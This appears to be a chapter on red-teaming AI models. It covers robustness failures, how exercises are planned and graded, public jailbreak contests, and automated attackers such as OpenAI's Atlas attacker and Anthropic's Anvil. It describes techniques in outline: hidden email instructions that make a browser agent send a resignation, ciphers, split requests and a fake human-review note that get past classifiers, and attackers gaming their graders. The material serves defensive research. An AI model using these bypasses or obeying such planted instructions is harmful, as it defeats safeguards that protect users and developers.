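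### Overfitting and other kinds of change

A defender may learn to resist only the attack it sees in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against one-step attacks that made large changes to images, the networks learned to resist those attacks but had no resistance to multi-step PGD attacks and did badly on unaltered images. A one-step attack produces such a narrow range of examples that a network can learn their peculiarities.

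A defender can also overfit to its training pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the error rate under attack on new pictures. The error rate fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, although the loss on the training pictures kept falling. Stopping when the error rate was lowest made the original method as robust as newer methods that had seemed to improve on it. Anyone who stops early this way needs one set of pictures for choosing when to stop and another for the final test.

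Training against small changes to every pixel doesn't guarantee robustness to a large change to a few pixels or to a slight rotation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that improving one kind of robustness can reduce another. In data like those of Tsipras and colleagues, the reliable input resists small changes but can be reversed by one large change, while the weakly predictive inputs resist a single large change but not many small ones. On such data, no classifier can do better than guessing on average across the two attacks. On real images, models trained against several kinds of change usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error than models trained against one kind and tested on it. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports testing 16 models against nine kinds of attack and finding worst-case accuracy below random guessing.

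### Defences that hid their gradients

PGD needs a useful gradient, so a defence can appear strong by spoiling the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that were said to resist attackers who could read the network's weights. Seven of them relied on spoiled gradients. Some included a step such as rounding, which has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, which made the gradient from one run unreliable for the next, or put the image through so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

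The researchers found a way round each obstacle. They ran the rounding step as designed but calculated the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. They averaged gradients over many random runs and rewrote the long computations in terms of different variables. These attacks broke six defences completely and one partly under the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' method kept without the encoding. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, which did not teach it to resist stronger ones. Another defence resized and padded pictures at random. Its designers had dismissed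 a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but an attack that averaged over the random choices cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- An attacker who cannot read the weights does better than one who can.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
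- Much larger changes do not make the attack more successful.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes.

Mądry and colleagues had run all of these checks on their own defence, though passing them does not prove a defence secure.

### Where the leaderboard stands

The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. Bunzel's 2026 comparison gives these figures for the most robust model on each test set:

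| Test set | Largest change per number (scale 0–255) | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small pictures, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2017, but the most robust model still misclassifies a quarter of the attacked pictures. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

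More computation alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and estimated that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on pictures altered to fool the researchers' best network. Roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer looked like their original labels, so a reasonable answer counted as a mistake on the benchmark.

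### What changes for language models

An attacker can calculate a gradient for a language model, but following it rarely leads to another real word because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Attack programs therefore have to try many substitutions. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this search as close to random and notes that it often produces gibberish. It also reports that people were still finding stronger attacks than programs did.

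Attacks on language models also have no agreed equivalent of *ε*, the limit on how much an attacker may alter an image. That limit makes sense because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the correct label stays the same. A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces forbidden content, whatever the user typed, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything and can't compare two defences at a common attack size. They also have to decide what counts as an attack, since getting a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied reveals at most a minor flaw.

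Success is also harder to grade, because people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. Researchers often use another language model as the grader, and Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Some graders count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. If the defence filters replies with a model similar to the grader, both may miss the same harmful replies, making the defence look better than it is. Some prompt injections are easier to grade, because a program can check, for example, whether the model sent an email it should not have. Over-refusal is hard to measure too, because usefulness has no single score like accuracy on unaltered pictures.

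Rando and colleagues also point out that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. They are answering the view that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial pictures, since an image classifier must still label cats correctly, whereas a language model should never give instructions for building a bomb. They recommend that researchers also study narrower, formally defined problems, like the picture problem with its limit on pixel changes.

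Checks by outsiders exposed many weak image defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that later attacks broke, and predicts that this will happen less often with language models because running and attacking them costs so much. The adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran later that year count against this prediction. But companies often update their models without announcing it, so outsiders may be unable to repeat a test on the same version.

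## Planning and running a red-team exercise with people

Before people attack a chatbot or an agent, somebody has to decide what counts as success, who should try, and who will fix what they find. Success is harder to define than for an image classifier, where an attack succeeds if the label changes. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have published accounts of how they plan and run these exercises. Each company describes its own work, so the accounts are better evidence of how to organise an exercise than of how much safer it makes a product.

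### Write the threat model

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe Microsoft's practice. They advise starting from the harm a system could do and working backwards to how someone might cause it. In their experience, this is more likely to turn up real risks than starting from a list of attack techniques.

For each attack, the red team writes down the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In one example, the system is an assistant that summarises email and the actor is a scammer. The technique is prompt injection, and the weakness it exploits is that language models are bad at telling instructions from data. The impact is that the user clicks a malicious link, which might steal data or install harmful software.

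Red-teamers can also play users with no hostile intent. Microsoft's testers, for example, have played users in distress. In another exercise, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss without specifying either one's gender, then labelled the genders by hand in 50 images per prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it.

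A threat model also shows what to leave out. If a small model cannot read encoded text, the team can skip attacks that hide requests in codes. When the scope is vague, attacks get left out by chance. Ganguli and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to make the assistant "behave badly" and left the instructions open to encourage creativity. The models were trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, so the exercise did not test that risk.

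### Choose the version and the access

Testers can attack a model at several stages, and Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, compare them:

| Version | What testing it can show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do | Harder to use, and unlike what users will get |
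| Before release, some safeguards | Whether the model refuses what it should | Still unlike the released product |
| Before release, safeguards in model and product | Whether filters around the model work too | May lack monitoring and action against abusive accounts |
| After release | How the complete product holds up | Users meet the flaws before the developer hears of them |

A team must also choose whether to test the model alone or the whole product. Testing the model alone suits a developer who supplies it to many products. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that flaws in a model may not carry over to the finished product, and that testing only the model misses flaws in the rest of the product. In one video-processing product, they found that an outdated component let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file, a flaw that testers would have missed if they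 had only chatted with the model.

Deeper access helps testers find more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, attacked the company's classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents about the safeguards and their known flaws, and the classifiers' live scores. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of protection.

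They found that a false note saying a human had reviewed the content could get past the classifiers. They also got harmful requests through by using ciphers or by splitting them into harmless-looking pieces. Few real attackers would have this much help, so such a test is good for finding flaws but a poor way to estimate how often outsiders would succeed. Anthropic's account gives no success rates or hours of work, so readers cannot tell how hard the flaws were to find.

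### Recruit the testers

Crowd workers supply many attacks, but the quality varies. Ganguli and colleagues recruited most of their workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Because they were paid per task, some workers reused a template, such as asking for an insult about one group after another.

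Some attacks also needed expert graders. When a model gave instructions for making a bomb or a drug, the researchers couldn't be sure the worker knew whether they would work. Microsoft brings in specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, and OpenAI had scientists test how well its o1 models could design biology experiments. For the email assistant, a team might want security specialists to hide the instructions and office workers to notice when a summary leaves out something urgent.

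Testers' languages matter too. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' safety training was only in English, but it carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that this may not hold for languages with less training text.

A company's own staff can start testing early and can work on systems too confidential to show outsiders. Outsiders bring knowledge the company lacks and have less reason to want a good result. At OpenAI, staff usually choose the first areas to test, and outsiders then narrow or widen them. Ahmad and colleagues note that early access can give outside testers an advantage in their own research or business. Outsiders are also less independent if the company pays them and decides what they may publish.

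### Set the rules and stopping points

Open-ended instructions work well for finding unknown risks, while assigned goals make it easier to cover a known list and compare systems. Ganguli and colleagues used open-ended instructions but later suggested combining the two, because their workers tried some attacks that a fixed list would have missed but overlooked some obvious topics.

The team should set a limit on hours, attempts or money before it starts, so that it can't stop just because the results look good. Money is a useful measure because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues put it, the practical aim of security is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports how much it cost to jailbreak four companies' models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini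 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while the testers found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tests of agents need a different kind of stopping point, because agents can do damage during the test. Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests, uses simulated environments, checks beforehand whether anyone can break out of them, and monitors what the agents do. Its rules require a person to operate each agent, and it bans contestants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

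### Protect the testers

The work involves thinking like an abuser and reading what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups. Ganguli and colleagues asked people who manage content moderators for advice and then took several precautions:

- They described the likely content before anyone agreed to take part.
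- They told attackers to choose topics within their own limits and to take breaks.
- They paid the people who reviewed finished conversations at least $20 an hour, with no quota.
- They gave reviewers a preview of each conversation and let them skip it.
- They ran a group chat where reviewers could talk to each other and to the researchers.

In a survey of the reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, and anyone badly affected might have stopped answering.

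### Record every attempt

OpenAI asks testers to save the full conversation, the type of problem, a risk level and their reasons for choosing that level. Testers also need to record the exact version of the system, since the developer may change it the following week. They need to record failed attempts as well as successful ones so that someone can calculate a success rate.

Even then, the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which people could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. Contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them, and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The paper uses the lower figure, but if the contest had recorded only submissions, the success rate against the same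 models would have been four times as high.

### Grade the findings

Ganguli and colleagues measured how far graders disagree by having three reviewers re-grade 1,000 attacks and calculating Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On a five-point scale, kappa for the attacker and the reviewers was only 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's grade raised it to 0.55. A team can expect better agreement if it writes down criteria with examples first, and it should check agreement by having several people grade the same sample.

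In the contest Dziemian and colleagues describe, a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final reply hid the action from the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues find language models adequate for spotting hate speech but unreliable in specialist fields. When a finding breaks no existing rule, OpenAI has to decide whether to write a new rule or change how it wants the model to behave.

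The next step is to judge how serious a finding is. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that get AI models to help with cyberattacks. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

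Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a tester uses a jailbreak to make a model find this flaw, either just before it became public or today:

| Axis | Just before the flaw became public | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | High, if no other tool can find the flaw | 0, because every scanner detects it |
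| Breadth: how many kinds of task does it work on? | 0 if it works only on this flaw | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little effort turns it into an attack? | High if the model does most of the work | Not scored |
| Discoverability: how easily can attackers get the technique? | 0 if it took months of specialist work and stays secret; the maximum if it is public | Not scored |
| Level | The total sets a minimum | CJS-0 |

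Graders can raise a level but can't lower it. In 2021 they might have raised this one, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise a level, even if the jailbreak is narrow. The model does the same thing in both cases, so a severity grade needs a date and a note of which other tools the graders compared the model with. A score of zero for capability gain also ends the grading, so testers who first demonstrate a jailbreak on an old flaw should try it on harder tasks before anyone dismisses it.

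The industry has not settled on one scale. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, proposed a framework for grading jailbreaks that also considers capability gains, scope and ease of use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the usual system for scoring software flaws.

### Report, fix and retest

A useful report states who the testers were, what access they had, how many hours they worked, which version they tested and when, and which risks they left out. A public version should omit working attacks that are not yet widely known. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, recommends disclosing the limits of results instead of presenting a score as a full measure of risk. Feffer and colleagues write that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close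 to "security theater".

Outsiders can't make a company act on what they find. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he writes that developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables and don't promise to fix anything.

Findings can go unaddressed inside a company too. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. This frees the testers to move on to the next product, but a finding may wait if the product team has other priorities. Before testing starts, the two sides should agree on who will be responsible for each fix and when it will be due.

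A fix can remove one attack or a whole class of them. The government testers found a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request by encoding the conversation. In response, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that encoding. The video product's developers replaced the outdated component and cut the new one off from the network, which should limit the damage from the next flaw in it.

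Developers can also turn findings into tests that they run on every new version. When OpenAI's testers found prompts that got the image generator DALL-E 3 to make forbidden images, the company used another model to write many variations. It then checked automatically that the system refused or rewrote each one. These tests are easy to repeat, but people still need to try new attacks on the repaired system. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair.

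### Public competitions and bug bounties

Competitions offer prizes to anyone who can break a system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest on Gray Swan's website in which people tried to make agents break their rules. Contestants could attack in conversation or hide instructions in material the agent would read. Software judged the attacks first, and government experts could review appeals. Dziemian and colleagues describe another contest, which allowed only hidden instructions and required the agent to both cause the harm and conceal it.

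| | Agent contest | Hidden-instruction contest |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks in late 2025 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |

In the agent contest, hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct conversation in 5.7%. Contestants chose their own methods and targets, so the gap may partly reflect which contestants used each method and which targets they attacked. In the later contest, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers gave the models random false names so that contestants would not favour a particular company.

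Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on the danger from a single attack, because contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. But the rates are averages that include beginners' failures, so a skilled attacker might do better. The number of successes also doesn't measure how many separate flaws there are. One contestant submitted 63 nearly identical winning attacks, which all told the agent that it was in a simulation and together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

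When the organisers tried successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone collecting attacks for later tests will therefore get more from successful attacks on strong models than from a larger number of successful attacks on weak ones.

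Gray Swan relaunched its contest site in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for attacks that use hidden instructions. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the new contest. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the targets include the software that surrounds models in real products. According to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026), the public site offers only models with safeguards. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements.

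The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. The new site has beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in more people.

A bug bounty pays for valid reports and usually has no closing date. Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that no other leading developer offers a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's experience, public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find flaws that require deep technical knowledge. A bounty does not show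 how many people looked and found nothing, so a month without reports is poor evidence that a system is secure.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it does not set a number of hours or a pass mark. A code of practice gives more detail on how developers can comply. METR (2025), an evaluation group, based a template safety policy mainly on that code and partly on a California law, SB 53. An earlier version of the template included independent outside assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents and a review at least once a year. METR warns that following the template may not be enough to comply. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but does not require them to use any.

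Several large developers updated their safety policies in 2026 as deadlines approached. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), these policies sometimes lacked truly independent audits, numerical limits on risk or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Without numerical limits, a developer can run the required tests, find serious flaws and still have no internal rule that would delay the release.

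## Building an automated attacker

Paying people to write attacks limits how many a team can collect and how much they vary. Perez and colleagues used a language model instead in 2022 for this reason. But their untrained attacker seldom succeeded, and their most aggressive trained one repeatedly generated questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Much of the later research tries to produce attacks that are both successful and varied.

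### Five kinds of attacker

The simplest attacker is an ordinary language model prompted to write attacks on a given topic, usually with an example or two. A team sends these attacks to a target that stays fixed throughout.

An automated attacker can search for prompts by keeping a pool of them, rewriting some, trying the new versions on the target and keeping the ones that score best. Some searches sort the pool into a grid, for example by topic and writing style, and keep the best prompt in each cell so that one very successful attack can't crowd out the rest. People have to choose the grid's headings, and *DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that one such method also needed human-written attacks to start from. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches more broadly, for categories of ordinary request that lead a model to break its developer's rules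 for its character. The paper's reason is that real users are unlikely to type the odd strings that prompt optimisers find.

Many of those strings come from gradient attacks, which use the target's weights. A typical attack adds text to a harmful request to make the target begin its reply by agreeing. The gradient gives a rough estimate of which changes to the added text would make that opening more probable. The program tries the most promising changes, keeps the best and repeats. An attacker who can't read the target's weights can prepare the text on a model that anyone can download. According to *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), such text has sometimes worked on commercial models too.

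Reinforcement learning trains an attacker by updating its weights over thousands of attempts. An agent usually works with fixed weights: it reads the target's reply, works out why the attack failed and writes a new attack, often over many turns.

| Attacker | Access it needs | Main cost | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Send text and read replies | Very little | Few attacks work |
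| Search over prompts | Replies and a grader's score | Many queries to the target | Varies only what its designers thought to vary |
| Gradient attack | Weights of the target or a similar model | Running the model many times for each attack | Text that no ordinary user would write |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | Replies and scores in bulk | A training run, after which each attack is cheap | Repeats itself and exploits the grader's mistakes |
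| Agent that revises | Replies over many turns | Many calls to a strong model for each target | Depends on the underlying model, which may refuse to attack |

Against current models, revising an attack helps much more than disguising it. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. Fixed disguises almost never worked.

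### Why rewarding success alone produces repetition

Suppose attack A works 90% of the time and attack B works 80% of the time. An attacker that uses A with probability *p* and B otherwise earns an average reward of 0.9*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 + 0.1*p*. This average increases with *p*, so the best policy is to use A every time and never try B, which results in strategy collapse.

The same pressure affects which topics an attacker chooses. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) describes experiments in which trained attackers tended to abandon topics on which they rarely succeeded and move to easier ones. A developer who reads only the overall success rate might not notice that the attacker has stopped testing the harder topics, where the target may still have rare failures.

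An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for novelty as well, for example by scoring attacks lower when they resemble earlier ones. However, *DiveR-CT* reports that rewards based on past attacks can encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could also raise its novelty score by padding its attacks with arbitrary text, so they added a penalty for length.

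### Choosing the goals first

Beutel and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, split the job in two. An ordinary language model is good at listing varied things an attacker might want, even if it can't achieve them. Reinforcement learning is good at achieving a given goal. Their procedure therefore runs as follows:

1. A language model writes a long list of goals, either from a few examples or from an existing collection of human attacks. With each goal it writes a test for the grader. If the goal is to make an assistant recommend daily exercise, the test asks whether the reply urges daily exercise.
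2. The attacker receives one goal and an example attack, which doesn't have to work.
3. The attacker writes an attack, the target replies, and another language model applies the test. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes the success score.
4. The attacker sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and then tries the same goal again in a different way. In training it gets five attempts per goal.

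The reward multiplies several scores:

reward = success × similarity to the example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity score applies only to the first attempt, and the difference score only to later ones. Examples for different goals differ, so attacks that stay close to them differ too.

The researchers multiply the two scores so that an attack must both work and be new to score above zero. Suppose the attacker has just used attack A. Repeating A scores 0.9 for success and 0 for difference, while a novel prompt that never works scores 0 for success and 1 for difference. If the researchers added the scores, the useless prompt would beat the repeat, and the attacker might end up producing prompts that are new but don't work. Multiplying gives both a total of 0. If attack B scores 0.7 for difference, its total is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

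The difference score is calculated from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The score is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. Two attacks that use the same trick, such as asking for a satirical article, can score as different because they concern different crimes. The researchers therefore removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal and compared what was left, which they call style.

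In tests of these rewards, the attackers were models about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. In the jailbreak test, each attacker made ten attempts at each of 654 goals, and an automatic moderation filter classified the replies as safe or unsafe. The "novelty reward" in the table comes from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). Higher diversity means the attacks were less alike.

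| Attacker | Attempts that worked | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with a novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Trained with goals and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

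The last attacker's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of the attacker trained on success alone, but its attacks were far more varied. Counting only whether at least one of the ten attempts worked would have hidden the difference, because the attacker trained on success alone and the ones that made repeated attempts all reached 100% on that measure. Results also varied between training runs, most of all for the novelty reward, whose success rate had a spread of 42 points across three runs, so a team that trains a single attacker may get a poor one by chance.

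The diversity figures also don't show that the attackers seldom achieved their assigned goals. In this test, the success score averaged the results of the goal's own test and the moderation filter, and the attackers mostly learned to satisfy the filter by getting GPT-4 Turbo to write something unsafe, whether or not it matched the goal. By the goals' own tests, the attacker trained with goals and examples succeeded 15% of the time, and the two that made repeated attempts succeeded only 3% of the time.

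Separating goals from attacks worked better for prompt injection, where the goal's own test was the only measure of success. The researchers trained the attackers to hide instructions in web pages, then tested them on hiding instructions in the results that software tools return to a model instead. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time and the full method 35%, with almost the same overall diversity (0.23 and 0.20).

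### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

A year later, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described OpenAI's use of a trained attacker on its Atlas browser, whose agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. The attacker writes text for a web page or email to try to make the agent do something harmful, such as send money. The harm may come only after dozens of steps, so the attacker's rewards are rare and delayed. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle such rewards.

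While it is still reasoning about an attack, the attacker can also send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's written reasoning and every action it took. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before committing to a final version. If the attack fails, this record helps the attacker tell whether the agent never read the planted text or read it and rejected it, which a verdict of failure alone would not reveal. OpenAI counts on its access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders don't have, to find attacks before they do.

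In OpenAI's published example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its contents as instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. According to OpenAI, other attacks unfolded over hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in external reports.

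OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that still worked. It had already released the resulting model to all Atlas users when it described the work in December 2025. OpenAI could also use the attack records to improve defenses outside the model, such as monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. It can feed attacks that it sees in real use into the same process.

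The account usefully describes how to connect an attacker to a product, but it is weak evidence that the product became safer. OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, or count the harmless tasks that the new agent wrongly refused. The company doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

### Anthropic's Anvil and the human testers

Human testers found Anthropic's safeguards hard to break. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. In one bounty on biological weapons, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese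 press report.

In February 2026 Anthropic had set itself the goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty hunters together. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that it met this goal in October. The system, which Anthropic presented in November under the name Anvil, runs many copies of its model Claude in parallel. Researchers can suggest opening strategies, such as splitting a request over several turns or switching languages, and each copy then revises its attack after every reply. Anthropic compared Anvil with people in three areas:

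| Test | The same for both sides | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 8 questions and 3 generations of classifier | Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, people weeks to months | Anvil did better on 23 of 24 combinations and tied on 1 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 6 tasks and 4 model set-ups | People tried only 22 of the 24 combinations | Anvil succeeded on all 24; people reported success on 11 |
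| Leaks of a model's hidden reasoning | The type of leak | People sent about 2.04 million requests in all, Anvil about 132,000 | First substantive leak after 435 requests for Anvil and about 102,200 for people |

The biological test is the most convincing of the three, because each side faced the same questions and classifiers and Anthropic had announced the comparison beforehand. 智东西 reports that Anvil's attacks were also more severe on average for equal numbers of requests, so its lead did not come only from trying more often. But the 24 combinations are not independent trials, since they pair the same eight questions with three related classifiers. Anthropic also ran the contest and judged the result, using the broad standard of which findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

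The ratio of 435 to 102,200 is an imperfect measure of Anvil's efficiency because each number marks only the first success, and luck affects when that comes. The experts took just over 27 hours to reach theirs, or about one request a second, so they must have been using scripts too. A count of requests also leaves out the computation Claude uses to decide what to send. A better sign of Anvil's efficiency is that it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by 102,200 requests. The worst leaks that each side found were about equally serious.

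Some of Anvil's advantage comes from its tools. Anthropic's previous automated attacker could back up in a conversation and try another path, but it had no tool for probing the classifiers' scores, which ordinary attackers don't see. With a similar budget, it completed 75 of 124 cyber tasks and Anvil completed 118. Stronger versions of Claude also generally made Anvil more successful. When researchers left the attacking model's own safeguards on, the safeguards blocked 97% of its sessions. Beutel and colleagues had likewise started from a model without safety training, because a safety-trained model might have refused to attack.

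Anvil also lets developers measure how much harder a safeguard makes an attacker's work. On the cyber tasks, safeguards raised the number of messages needed by up to 28 times. On hidden reasoning, successive improvements cut the share of old, replayed attacks that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.4%, but Anvil, which could adapt, still got through. On the model Opus 5.5, it needed 9,003 requests before half of its sessions had produced a substantive leak, up from 2,631.

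### What people still do

How people define harm can decide who wins. The human experts reported eleven cyber successes, but in nine of them they had used a second, less protected model to write or run part of the attack. Anthropic rejected those nine because it required the protected model to carry out every step. That rule is reasonable for testing one model's safeguards, but a criminal would have no reason to follow it.

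People also notice kinds of failure that a machine misses. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the human and Anvil attacks on the biological classifiers into 54 strategies. Both people and Anvil used 30 of them, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. The strategies that only people used were less effective, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for Anvil's own, but a team relying on Anvil alone might have missed a third of the list. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier Anthropic agent that held hundreds of conversations at once with test models and uncovered seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted. Nobody has a complete list of such behaviours for a real model, so researchers can't tell how many an agent has missed.

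Human testers and automated attackers can work together. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the government testers who attacked its classifiers also built automated systems to refine their attacks.

Finally, people have to check the grader. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* reports that none of the human participants could elicit a reply that a classifier rated more than 50% likely to be toxic, and cites this as evidence of the strength of automatic red-teaming. But at least part of the machine's lead over people came from false alarms. One of its listed successes, which the classifier rated 99% likely to be toxic, is a mild reply to a question about cats, saying that they are not capable of being friends with humans.

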